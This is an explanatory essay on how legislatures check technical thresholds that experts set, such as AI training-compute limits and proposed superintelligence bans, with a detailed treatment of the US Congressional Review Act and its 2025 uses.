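# How legislatures check technical thresholds set by experts: vetoes, objections and approval votes

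## Why legislatures delegate technical limits and keep a check on them

A delegated threshold is a number or definition that determines who or what a law covers. An agency, minister or commission sets or changes it under a power that the legislature grants in a law called the enabling act. Limits on pollutants in air and water are familiar examples. Other thresholds set how many users an online platform can have, or how much computation can go into an AI model, before the platform or the model's developer takes on extra duties. Legislatures that delegate this power often keep the right to cancel a threshold after it is set, or require that they vote to approve it before it takes effect. The United States Congress, the two legislative bodies of the European Union and the UK Parliament each have their own version of these checks.

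Legislators decide that drinking water should be safe and that somebody must enforce this. They do not usually choose between lead limits of 10, 15 or 20 micrograms per litre, because that choice depends on toxicology, on what laboratories can measure and on how old pipes contaminate clean water. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a US advocacy group critical of delegation, examined the statutes behind major federal regulations from two separate years and argued that Congress can write detailed laws and historically has. But it made an exception for standards that need technical fact-finding, and gave a lead limit of 15 micrograms per litre as an example of a line almost never found in a statute. This exception is stronger support for delegating such limits because it comes from a critic rather than an agency.

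A limit on AI training works in much the same way. Legislators might require safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, but somebody else has to keep that number sensible. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and some US laws and bills set it at 10^26.

The usual explanation for delegation is expertise, because voters do not elect legislators for their knowledge of water chemistry. Workload matters about as much. A legislature that voted separately on every contaminant, engine and appliance would have little time for anything else. Statutes are also slow to amend, which is a serious problem when the facts behind a limit keep changing.

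Expertise alone cannot explain delegation, because a legislature could hire its own experts. Stiglitz's *Delegating for Trust* treats Congress's failure to build that capacity as a puzzle, and suggests that Congress may delegate because administrative procedures make a decision credibly rational and transparent. A US agency normally has to publish its proposal, answer comments and defend its reasons in court, whereas a member of Congress can vote for a number without giving any reason. If Stiglitz is right, the procedure is part of the benefit of delegating, and a check that lets legislators discard the result without giving reasons sacrifices some of that benefit.

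Courts limit what a legislature may delegate, but only loosely. *Separation of Powers*, a guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), traces the American limit to 1825, when Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished "important subjects", which Congress must settle itself, from "mere details", which others may fill in. By 1989 the Supreme Court required only that Congress clearly state the general policy, the agency that would apply it and the boundaries of that agency's authority. This test is easy to pass. For example, the Court unanimously upheld the Clean Air Act's instruction to set air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", which leaves the actual concentrations to the Environmental Protection Agency. Since judges rarely take a delegated power away, most of the supervision falls to the legislature that granted it. A number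 that decides whether a company may build its most powerful AI system may not be a mere detail in Marshall's sense.

### Training compute, and why a limit on it goes out of date

During training, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A chip that performs 10^15 of these a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would need less than twelve days. Drafters must also choose which operations count. *The Frontier Act* (2026), in the bill text from the Office of Representative Trahan, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing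 model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification.

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a proxy for the model's abilities, which are what people worry about, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that took 10^25 operations at the outset would then take about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A legal limit that stayed at 10^25 would soon fail to cover models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. To keep covering them, it would have to fall by a factor of ten roughly every two years.

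*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this erosion as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute, and identifies related weaknesses. A developer can distil a large model's abilities into another model using much less compute, or get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which does not add to its training compute.

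A limit on training compute probably shouldn't fall on a fixed schedule. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats algorithmic progress as setting only the fastest rate at which a limit might need to fall. The right number also depends on whether new AI systems help attackers more than defenders, who might misuse them, and how well society has adapted, so the limit could fall more slowly, stay the same, or even rise. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise warns that thresholds can end up too loose or too strict, and recommends reviewing them at least once a year.

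The main practical reason to delegate a compute limit is that it needs frequent revision as training becomes more efficient, and few legislatures reopen a statute every year. These revisions are awkward to supervise because each one combines a measurement of efficiency gains with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, on which experts have no special authority.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

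The strictest use of such a limit would be a ban. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The statement says the ban should stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, later counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

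The one-sentence statement contains no number, working definition, or procedure for deciding when scientists agree or when the public has given its support. The law firm DDG read it as requiring an independent scientific body to verify safety, controls on computing power, and democratic validation through either a consultation of citizens or a mandate from a legislature. A legislature could turn this into law by putting the prohibition in the act itself and the working definition in a technical annex, which experts would revise as the technology changes. The annex would then contain the delegated threshold, so the prohibition's effect would depend largely on who can stop a revision.

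Existing drafts come close to this design but don't quite match it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a model treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty limits compute instead, and a Coalition Technical Body may elaborate and modify the list of dangerous activities. In the published version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They say nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they choose a low limit because they think one that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. That reasoning seems defensible,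 but the limit is only partly an estimate, because it also reflects a decision about which mistake to risk. By their figures, two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so new runs of that size would become illegal.

The treaty's limits could change after it entered into force, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in modifications so that changes are fast. National legislatures would presumably vote on joining, but whether they would also vote on later changes to the limits is probably more important for democratic control.

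In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, amid what Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described as growing fears of systems escaping human control. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system by a threshold of 10^25 operations, which the secretary of a new department would adjust each year. According to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a board of AI experts would give the new agency independent scientific and technical advice. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law.

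The British bill uses a different kind of definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Under it, a superintelligent system is one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the authorities responsible for that security. The non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government answered that it was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A bill of this kind rarely passes without government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* rated it unlikely to get much beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November 2026. The bill is relevant here because of how it divides the work between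 ministers and Parliament.

### Veto, approval and the five features of a check

Veto and approval procedures both formally give legislators the final decision, but they differ in who must assemble a majority. Under a veto procedure, a rule stands unless its opponents assemble a majority in the legislature to defeat it. Under an approval procedure, a rule has no effect until its supporters assemble a majority to approve it.

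ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill (which may differ in detail), uses both approval votes and vetoes. Ministers must list certain AI abilities as "precursor skills", among them cyberattack and human manipulation, and developers must take precautions against improving them. Parliament would have to approve any new skill a minister wanted to add. Ministers could also set thresholds that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a skill has materially improved, and these would fall under the bill's default veto procedure. This split is reasonable if choosing skills is a political decision and setting thresholds is a technical one, but a strict enough threshold can matter more than an extra skill. According to Congress Docket's summary, a US Senate bill, S. 2938, would instead require congressional approval for an alternative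 to its definition of an advanced system, which rests on a 10^26 threshold.

The distinction between veto and approval is only the start, and two vetoes can differ enormously in strength. Five features describe any check of this kind:

- What happens if the legislature does nothing. This matters most, because legislatures do nothing about most technical rules. Silence keeps the number alive under a veto procedure and kills it under an approval procedure.
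- Who can act. The power may belong to one chamber acting alone, to both together, or to both plus a president. Each extra body whose consent is necessary weakens a veto. With approval the effect reverses, and each extra body gives opponents another place to stop the rule.
- What majority is needed. Take a chamber of 700 members where 500 turn up and all of them vote. A simple majority is 251. A majority of all members is 351, or 70 per cent of those in the room. If a veto needs 351 votes, every absent member in effect supports the rule.
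- How long there is. A short window may close before legislators have found independent technical advice. A long one leaves companies guessing, and if experts revise a limit every year, a six-month wait uses up half the life of each number.
- Whether the legislature can amend, or only accept or reject. Suppose an agency lowers a compute limit from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24, and a majority of legislators would prefer 10^24. If they can only reject, and rejection leaves the old limit in place, they are back at 10^25, further from what they wanted than the agency's number was.

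A legislature that cannot amend the experts' proposal must choose between it and whatever applies if it fails, even if members would prefer a different number. A vote to reject therefore does not show on its own whether members found the new limit too strict or too lax.

### Legitimacy and politicisation

Whether checks like these would help with a legal line around the most dangerous AI systems depends on what would make an expert-chosen threshold democratically legitimate and which interventions by elected politicians would politicise it.

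Views differ on what makes a limit set by experts legitimate. The least demanding view is that the enabling act is enough, because elected representatives chose the goal and the boundaries, and the experts who set the number only carry out that choice. A stricter view also requires the experts to give public reasons and the legislature to have a realistic chance to refuse. The strictest view requires the legislature to vote in favour of the limit. The 2025 statement seems to lean towards the strict end, since it is hard to infer "strong public buy-in" when a parliament has simply let a deadline pass. But a yearly vote that members cast along party lines, without looking at the evidence, is not much better.

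Politicisation here means replacing or overriding an expert estimate for reasons unrelated to its accuracy or to the goals of the enabling act. The definition is narrow so that it does not cover every vote against an expert. Legislators who reject a compute limit because the efficiency data behind it are two years old are not politicising it. If the act's purpose is public safety, legislators can also seek a lower limit without politicising it because they judge society less able to withstand an attack than the experts assumed. Legislators who raise the limit so that a company in their region escapes it are politicising it, as is a minister who pressures the expert body to produce the same result before any vote.

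Rejecting a limit because compliance would be too expensive is hard to judge, because the judgment depends on whether the enabling act made cost a consideration, and many acts are vague about this. Legislators also have mixed motives, and the stated reason for a vote may not be the real one. Telling the two apart requires the record of particular votes: what the experts estimated, what the legislature did with the estimate, and what its members argued at the time.

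## The US Congressional Review Act: how Congress cancels a rule

Until 1983, Congress often kept a simpler and stronger check than any it has now, the one-house legislative veto. The act that gave an agency a power also let one chamber, voting alone, cancel what the agency did with it. In the House of Representatives, 218 votes were enough even if all 435 members voted, and neither the Senate nor the president had a say. Justice Lewis Powell noted in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress had put legislative vetoes into "literally hundreds" of statutes since the 1930s.

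The Supreme Court ended the practice in a case about one man's deportation. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain in the country. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, either chamber could overrule such a decision, and the House did so by resolution. The Court ruled for Chadha by 7 votes to 2. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had performed a legislative act. Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha* quotes his holding that the Constitution requires "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President" for such an act.

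Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* summarises Justice Byron White's dissent as an objection to formalism, on the grounds that agencies now make much of the policy and Congress needs flexible ways to keep the balance. White also found it odd that Congress could give an agency the power to make binding rules but could not keep a simple means of stopping one. Burger's answer depends on treating the cancellation of a delegated decision as new law, and this is where the two disagreed.

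Burger's view prevailed, so Congress can now cancel a rule only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Before *Chadha*, 218 representatives could have cancelled a rule on their own. The ruling still allows Congress to write an approval procedure into law, as several bills propose.

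### From submission to signature

The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 lets Congress cancel a rule by passing a law, as *Chadha* requires, and speeds up that process, mainly in the Senate. *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, describes the steps.

Before a finished rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both chambers of Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Act covers most general policy that agencies make, including some nonbinding guidance, but not proposed rules or presidential executive orders. A president who set a compute limit by executive order would therefore avoid review, though an agency rule carrying out the order might not.

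The agency's report also states whether the rule is "major", which an office in the White House budget agency decides. A rule is major if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, raise costs or prices sharply, or significantly harm things such as competition, employment or innovation. A strict compute limit could plausibly meet any of these tests. Major rules must wait at least 60 days before they take effect, compared with 30 for most others, which gives Congress time to act before anybody has to comply. The extra delay can end early if either chamber votes down a disapproval resolution. Congress can cancel any final rule, major or not, before or after it takes effect.

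An agency can skip the 60-day wait if it finds "good cause", meaning that public notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must publish its reasons, which a court can review. (Rules on hunting, fishing and camping are also exempt from the wait.) Congress can still cancel a rule that takes effect this way. For example, if a new training method made small runs dangerous, an agency could lower a compute limit at once, and Congress could still vote to cancel the change later.

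The Act sets two 60-day periods and counts them differently. Members have 60 days to introduce a disapproval resolution, including weekends and holidays but excluding any formal adjournment of more than three days. In recent sessions Congress has held brief token sittings instead of adjourning, so this period usually lasts 60 calendar days. The Senate has 60 of its own sitting days from the rule's arrival to use the fast procedure. The House has no deadline except the end of the two-year Congress.

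That fast procedure matters because ordinary Senate bills generally need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block them. Once 20 calendar days have passed since the rule arrived, 30 senators can take the resolution out of committee by signing a discharge petition. Any senator can then move to consider it. Debate lasts ten hours at most, and a simple majority decides. The House has no equivalent procedure, so the majority party's leaders can block a resolution there by never scheduling it.

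Nobody can amend the resolution. The Act prescribes its text, with blanks for the agency and the name of the rule, and each resolution must cancel one whole rule. The text has no place for Congress to give its reasons, which matters if the agency wants to issue a replacement rule.

If both chambers pass the resolution and the president signs it, the rule ends. The law then treats it as though it had never taken effect, even if companies have been obeying it for months.

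### An example: a rule published in September 2025

Suppose an agency publishes a major rule on 8 September 2025, and both chambers receive it the same day. Senators can file a discharge petition from 28 September. The rule can take effect from 7 November, and the period for introducing a resolution ends at about the same time.

The Act includes a lookback period so that agencies can't avoid review by submitting rules just before Congress finishes for the year. If a rule arrives with fewer than 60 sitting days left in either chamber's session, all the review periods restart in the next session, as if the rule had arrived on that session's 15th sitting day. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning...* (2026) estimates that the period began on 19 August 2025, counting back from the end of the session on 3 January 2026. Such estimates are unofficial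 because the parliamentarians of the two chambers make the final decision.

The September rule falls inside the lookback period, so members could introduce a resolution against it until late March 2026, and the Senate could use the fast procedure until late May. A rule that reached Congress on 18 August would have had only the first review.

By late May the September rule could have been in force for more than six months. If experts revised a compute limit every autumn, each revision would be open to cancellation for most of the time it was in force. The new limit would apply in the meantime, but a developer planning a long training run might reasonably bet that the older one would return.

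### Why the Act works mainly after a change of party

In 2026, a resolution against a rule from that lookback period would go to President Trump, whose administration was in office when the agency issued it. Presidents seldom sign resolutions that cancel their own administration's rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. But when the presidency has just passed to the other party, the outgoing administration's rules from its last months are still open to review, and the new president has little reason to protect them. If the new president's party also controls both chambers, simple majorities are enough to cancel them. The Congressional Research Service found that the vast majority of successful disapprovals up to 2021 came just after such a transition.

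The following record comes from two counts by the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia: *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* and *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025 than in every previous year combined* (2025).

| President | Resolutions signed | Resolutions vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 16 | 1 |
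| Joe Biden | 3 | 11 |
| Donald Trump, second term, to 11 December 2025 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 17 |

Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions that became law. Of the 42, 22 date from 2025, more than from all earlier years combined. None of the 17 vetoed resolutions cancelled a rule. The count ends on 11 December 2025, so the total as of October 2026 could be higher.

Members also introduce many resolutions that fail. By November 2021 they had introduced well over 200, aimed at more than 130 rules, and Congress had cancelled 20 rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a resolution can still draw attention to a rule or put pressure on an agency, although the threat of cancellation was probably not very credible before 2017, when Congress had cancelled only one rule.

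The party pattern has exceptions. Presidents have less control over independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and may be more willing to sign a resolution against one of their rules. This complicates the design of an expert body for AI, because independence from the president would make it harder for him to influence the body's threshold in advance but would probably make him more willing to cancel it afterwards.

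Another exception covers rules that agencies never submitted. In March 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on car loans without sending it to Congress. The GAO later concluded that the guidance counted as a rule, and the Senate treated that opinion as a substitute for submission. Trump signed the cancellation of the guidance in May 2018, five years after the Bureau issued it. If an agency adjusted a compute limit through informal guidance, Congress could cancel it in the same way for as long as the guidance lasted. What counts as a rule became much more contentious in 2025.

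The date an agency publishes a technical threshold can matter more than the evidence for it. A threshold issued in the second year of a presidency is fairly safe, because the president whose agency issued it would have to sign the cancellation. The same threshold, with the same evidence, is vulnerable to cancellation if the agency issues it in the last autumn before a change of party. Cancelling it is not necessarily politicisation, but this is a poor way to catch technical mistakes, since a badly estimated limit from the second year would probably survive.

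### The ban on reissuing a cancelled rule

Once Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form", or issue a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorises it. That law would be an ordinary bill, which a Senate minority can block, so it would usually need 60 votes there, although the Senate can approve a cancellation with 51.

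The Act does not define "substantially the same", and the resulting doubt can last for decades. In 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an ergonomics standard to reduce injuries from lifting, repetitive movement and similar strains at work. Congress and the newly inaugurated President Bush cancelled it in 2001, the first time a rule was cancelled under the Act. In 2025 lawyers writing on Mondaq were still discussing how OSHA might regulate ergonomics again without breaking the ban. The ban is surely not the only reason for the delay, since the subject was politically difficult anyway, but an agency has little incentive to spend years on a standard that a court might strike down for resembling an old one.

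The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to compare an old rule with a new one, such as comparing their wording or checking whether the agency has fixed the problem that Congress identified. Two scholars, Finkel and Sullivan, proposed comparing costs and benefits, so that a new rule with a substantially different balance between them would count as different even if it used similar means.

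By November 2021 two agencies had reissued cancelled rules, both using something like the second method. The Department of Labor's rule concerned drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits, and the SEC's required companies extracting natural resources to disclose certain payments. In both cases a statute still required the agency to regulate after Congress cancelled the rule. Each agency read the speeches from the disapproval debate, decided what the central objection was, and changed the part of the rule that had drawn it. This approach seems sensible and is close to what the Act's sponsors said they intended. It works less well if members gave conflicting reasons or hardly any.

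Courts largely stayed out of this for years because the Act forbids judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. That changed with a dispute over reporting data breaches. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted broad privacy rules for internet providers and other telecommunications companies, including a requirement to report breaches of customer data. Congress cancelled all of these rules in 2017. In December 2023 the FCC adopted new rules that covered only breach reporting, and industry groups sued.

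A three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the new rules in *Ohio Telecom Ass'n v. FCC* (2025). According to Public Citizen's *Sixth Circuit rejects challenges to FCC data breach rule*, the panel held that the CRA's bar on judicial review protects only actions taken under the CRA itself, so judges may decide whether a later rule is too similar to a cancelled one. It then held that the new order was not substantially the same as the 2016 one, because breach reporting was only a small part of what Congress had cancelled. Judge Griffin dissented from both the holding that the CRA did not bar the order and a separate holding that the Communications Act gave the FCC authority to issue it.

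This narrow reading of the ban is no longer in force. On 31 July 2026, the Sixth Circuit granted a rehearing by the full court and vacated the panel's decision (*Ohio Telecom Ass'n v. FCC*, 2026). Neenan (2026) reported in *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* that the judges heard argument in October and asked both sides difficult questions.

The industry groups argued that the panel had made the ban "a virtual dead letter", according to Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Lawmakers, AGs Want FCC Data Breach Case Reheard* (2026). More than 20 Republican lawmakers also asked for the rehearing and described the Act as a source of "democratic accountability". Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, made a related objection as a commissioner in 2023. He argued that an agency could protect a rule from the Act by packaging it with others in one document, because if Congress cancelled the package,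 the agency could bring the rules back one at a time.

The FCC under Carr nevertheless defended the panel's decision. Its lawyers replied that Congress can still disapprove any later rule or take away the agency's authority by ordinary legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026). This is correct but not very reassuring, because an agency will normally bring back a cancelled rule under a president who favours it, and that president would veto a second disapproval. The ban is then the only part of the Act that still restrains the agency. But a broad reading of the ban would let one Congress, in the few months after an election, close off a subject for decades. Neither result seems to suit a number that experts are supposed to revise every year.

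### How far would a number have to move?

The FCC case concerns part of a larger package, so even a final ruling may not settle how the ban applies to a single number. Suppose an agency lowers a compute limit from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 operations and Congress cancels the change. Cancelling an amendment leaves the earlier rule in place, so the limit returns to 10^25. A year later, the agency wants to try again.

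Comparing the wording of the two rules does little to show whether they are the same, because the new rule could differ only in its figure, whether the agency chose 5.1 × 10^24 or 9 × 10^24. If identical surrounding text made two rules the same, the agency could never change the limit again without a new law. If any change to the figure made them different, the agency could evade the ban by changing the figure slightly.

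A more promising approach is to look for Congress's objection. If members said that the limit would burden universities, the agency could keep 5 × 10^24 and exempt them. If they said it was simply too low, the agency would have to raise it, but it might not learn from the debate how far. Some members may have wanted 8 × 10^24 and others no limit at all, but they would all have voted for the same prescribed sentence.

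A cost-benefit test would examine how many developers the limit covers, what they must pay and how much risk it removes. If the cancelled limit would have covered 40 models and a limit of 8 × 10^24 would cover 15, the second rule is probably different, even though its figure is less than twice as large. But if few developers train models between the two figures, the same change might make little difference. The answer would depend on the market at the time, so a court would need current data on training runs as well as the text of the two rules.

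Progress in training methods further complicates the comparison. In the earlier illustration, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that took 5 × 10^24 operations when Congress voted would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. If the agency then reissued the old figure, the rule would be more lenient, because models as capable as those the original rule covered could now stay below the limit. If the agency chose 1.7 × 10^24 instead, the limit would fall at the same level of ability as the one Congress rejected. A judge who compared figures would block the first rule and might allow the second, while a judge who compared the abilities covered could do the opposite. The second judge seems closer to the purpose of the ban, but would have to rely on the same disputed estimates of efficiency that the experts used.

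The panel's approach, if the full court restored it, would mainly help an agency that had put its limit in a larger rule. If the cancelled rule had also contained testing duties, security standards and reporting requirements, the agency could argue that the limit alone was a much smaller rule, and bring it back unchanged. An agency whose rule contained only the limit would gain little from this argument. Including the limit in a larger rule is also risky, because Congress can cancel only whole rules and could cancel every safety duty in the rule because of one unpopular number.

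Congress could remove much of this uncertainty in the enabling act. For example, it could provide that cancelling a revision blocks only the same limit or a stricter one, and only for a year. It could also specify whether "stricter" refers to the number of operations or to the abilities of the models covered.

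## What Congress cancelled in 2025 and 2026: efficiency limits, a size threshold and California's waivers

An agency that wants to replace a cancelled rule has to work out what Congress objected to. Members may think the experts got a number wrong, reject the goal it serves, or deny that the agency had the power to set it. Every disapproval resolution uses the same prescribed sentence, so evidence of members' reasons has to come from what they said. Several of the 22 resolutions that became law in 2025 cancelled technical limits, and the speeches about them give some idea of how closely Congress looked at the numbers.

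### A limit on tankless gas water heaters

Four of the 22 resolutions cancelled Energy Department rules on appliances. One of the rules covered tankless gas water heaters, which heat water as it flows instead of keeping a tank hot. The enabling act, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, requires the Department to review each efficiency standard at least every six years. Any new standard must save a significant amount of energy and be the strictest that is technologically feasible and economically justified.

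The Department published its new standard on 26 December 2024. It set a minimum uniform energy factor, which is roughly the share of the fuel's energy that ends up in the hot water. Heaters that hold less than two gallons and have burners above a certain power would have needed a factor of at least 0.89 to 0.93, depending on how much hot water they supply. Manufacturers had until December 2029 to comply.

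The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024) estimated that the average affected buyer would save $112 over the life of the heater. The higher price would pay for itself in 8.9 years, and a heater lasts about 20. Nationally, buyers would spend $88 million more a year on equipment and $187 million less on running it. Heaters bought over 30 years would use 1.9 per cent less energy, a saving of 0.58 quadrillion British thermal units. The Department also estimated benefits to the climate, but wrote that it would have chosen the same standard without counting them.

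The House debated the resolution for an hour on 27 February 2025. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Representative Latta, who led for the Republicans, argued that the standard failed the enabling act's test. He said the Department had estimated the extra cost of a new heater at $231, while industry estimates ranged from $450 to $665.

If the industry's and the Department's figures measure the same thing and nothing else in the Department's analysis changes, a heater that costs $450 more, instead of $231 more, turns the average saving of $112 into a loss of $107. At $665 more, the loss is $322. If the industry was right, the standard would have cost the average affected buyer money, and Congress had a good reason to reject it.

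But the debate did little to establish who was right. Latta did not explain how the industry had reached its figures, and Representative Pallone, who led the opposition, did not defend the $231. Pallone said instead that the standard would save consumers $3.1 billion over 30 years, which is close to the Department's estimate when it discounted future savings by 3 per cent a year. He did not mention that the estimate fell to $0.87 billion when the Department discounted them by 7 per cent. Latta also said that the rule would ban about 40 per cent of the tankless gas models on sale, and Pallone described the same fact by saying that 60 per cent already complied.

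Other Republicans objected to the goal. Representative Weber said that the government had "absolutely no business" making such decisions for families, an objection that would apply to any efficiency standard, however accurate its numbers.

Representative Jack said that Rinnai America, which had its headquarters and a plant in his Georgia district, was the only company making non-condensing tankless heaters in the United States. The standard would have removed these less efficient models from sale, and more than 500 of his constituents had jobs making and marketing them. Pallone replied that Rinnai was a Japanese company that could convert its plant for about $10 million, and that the other three major manufacturers, all American, supported the standard.

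The House passed the resolution by 221 votes to 198. The Senate followed on 10 April by 53 to 44, according to The Lobby News' *H.J.Res. 20*, and the resolution became law on 9 May. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, supported it, citing economic interests in his state, as Cama (2025) reported in *Congress passes legislation to undo Biden water heater rule*.

Congress therefore disputed the estimate and the goal, but hardly questioned the Department's authority. Rejecting the standard for its cost is not politicisation, because the enabling act makes cost part of the test. The case of the Georgia factory is harder to classify, because the Department also has to consider the economic impact on manufacturers, and had done so, but sparing one company because it employs local voters is plainly politicisation. Members with either motive cast the same vote, and the record doesn't show who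 had which motive.

The Department has since withdrawn the rule, so the older standard remains. The enabling act still requires the strictest standard that is feasible and justified, and the Department had concluded that this was the standard Congress cancelled. Unless costs or technology change before its next review, the Department will have trouble obeying both that act and the ban on reissuing the cancelled rule.

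### Fifty million payments a year

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises mortgage, student and payday lenders of any size. In other markets, its enabling act lets it supervise the "larger participants", which the Bureau defines by rule. Such a rule does little more than set a size threshold. The one Congress cancelled covered digital wallets and apps for sending money.

The CFPB's *Defining Larger Participants of a Market for General-Use Digital Consumer Payment Applications* (2024) set a threshold of 50 million consumer payments a year. The CFPB would supervise a nonbank company if it and its affiliates handled at least that many and it was not a small business. Examiners could then routinely ask for its records, test its transactions and rate its compliance. The rule added no new consumer protection duties, and companies below the threshold still had to obey existing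 law.

The Bureau's November 2023 proposal had set the threshold at 5 million payments. Twenty House Republicans wrote to complain that the Bureau expected to cover 17 companies but had not named them, and that it had not worked out who would bear the cost of compliance. The final rule raised the threshold to 50 million, so it presumably covered fewer companies, but the critics still opposed it.

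Representative French Hill opened the House debate on 9 April 2025 (Congressional Record, *Disapproving the Rule Submitted by the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection*, 2025). He said that the rule treated very different products as identical, that the public had only 30 days to comment, and that there was no apparent evidence of widespread harm. He objected mainly to the idea that "scale alone justifies the regulation". Representative Mike Flood called the rule a "regulatory power grab". In the Senate, the sponsor, Pete Ricketts, had argued that the rule would take the Bureau beyond banking into payment systems, according to the Congressional Record.

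Democrats answered mostly with evidence of fraud. Representative Maxine Waters said that fraud complaints involving payment apps rose by more than 460 per cent between 2018 and 2021. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate that a vote for the resolution was a vote for more scams and for letting Elon Musk's planned payment service escape scrutiny, according to the Congressional Record's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025).

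The Senate passed the resolution by 51 votes to 47 and the House by 219 to 211, according to We Vote Project's *A joint resolution disapproving the rule*. Trump signed it on 9 May 2025.

The sponsors disputed the Bureau's authority and the goal of supervising these companies. The figure of 50 million mattered little, since raising it to 100 million would not have answered Hill's objections. His claim that Congress never meant size to be enough is weak, because Congress wrote "larger participant" into the enabling act. The act separately lets the Bureau supervise a company of any size if it has reasonable cause to think that the company's conduct puts consumers at risk, but the Bureau used its size-based power for this rule. Hill's objection that the rule lumped different products together is stronger, because the act leaves the definition of the market to the Bureau's judgement.

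A limit on training compute is open to the same objection, because it also uses size as a proxy for danger. Raising the limit won't satisfy legislators who think a model's size is too weak an indicator of its risks. Their argument would be harder to make if the enabling act named compute as the criterion, but the payment app case suggests they could still win a vote.

### California's waivers

The water heater and payment app rules were ordinary lookback cases. In The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, Jones and Revesz counted 13 such cases among the 22. The other nine involved decisions that the Biden administration never sent to Congress, because it did not think they were rules.

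Three of the nine concerned vehicle emissions. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter limits than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. The EPA granted one in 2023 and two more in January 2025, just before President Biden left office.

Whether a waiver is a rule depends on a definition that the CRA borrows from an older statute. A rule is an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. But the CRA exempts rules of particular applicability, such as an approval of one company's prices. The Biden EPA treated each waiver as a decision on a single request that directly affected only California. The GAO confirmed that view in 2023.

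In early 2025 the EPA, now under Trump, submitted all three waivers to Congress as rules. The GAO again concluded that they were not rules, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, agreed. The CRA's fast Senate procedure applies only to rules, but Republicans passed the resolutions anyway, and Trump signed them.

There is some case for treating the waivers as general, because California is a huge car market and its limits affect what manufacturers build for everybody. But many decisions about one party have wide effects, and the exemption for such decisions would mean very little if that made them rules. Congress could instead have changed the Clean Air Act by an ordinary bill. Republicans presumably avoided this because it would have needed some Democratic votes.

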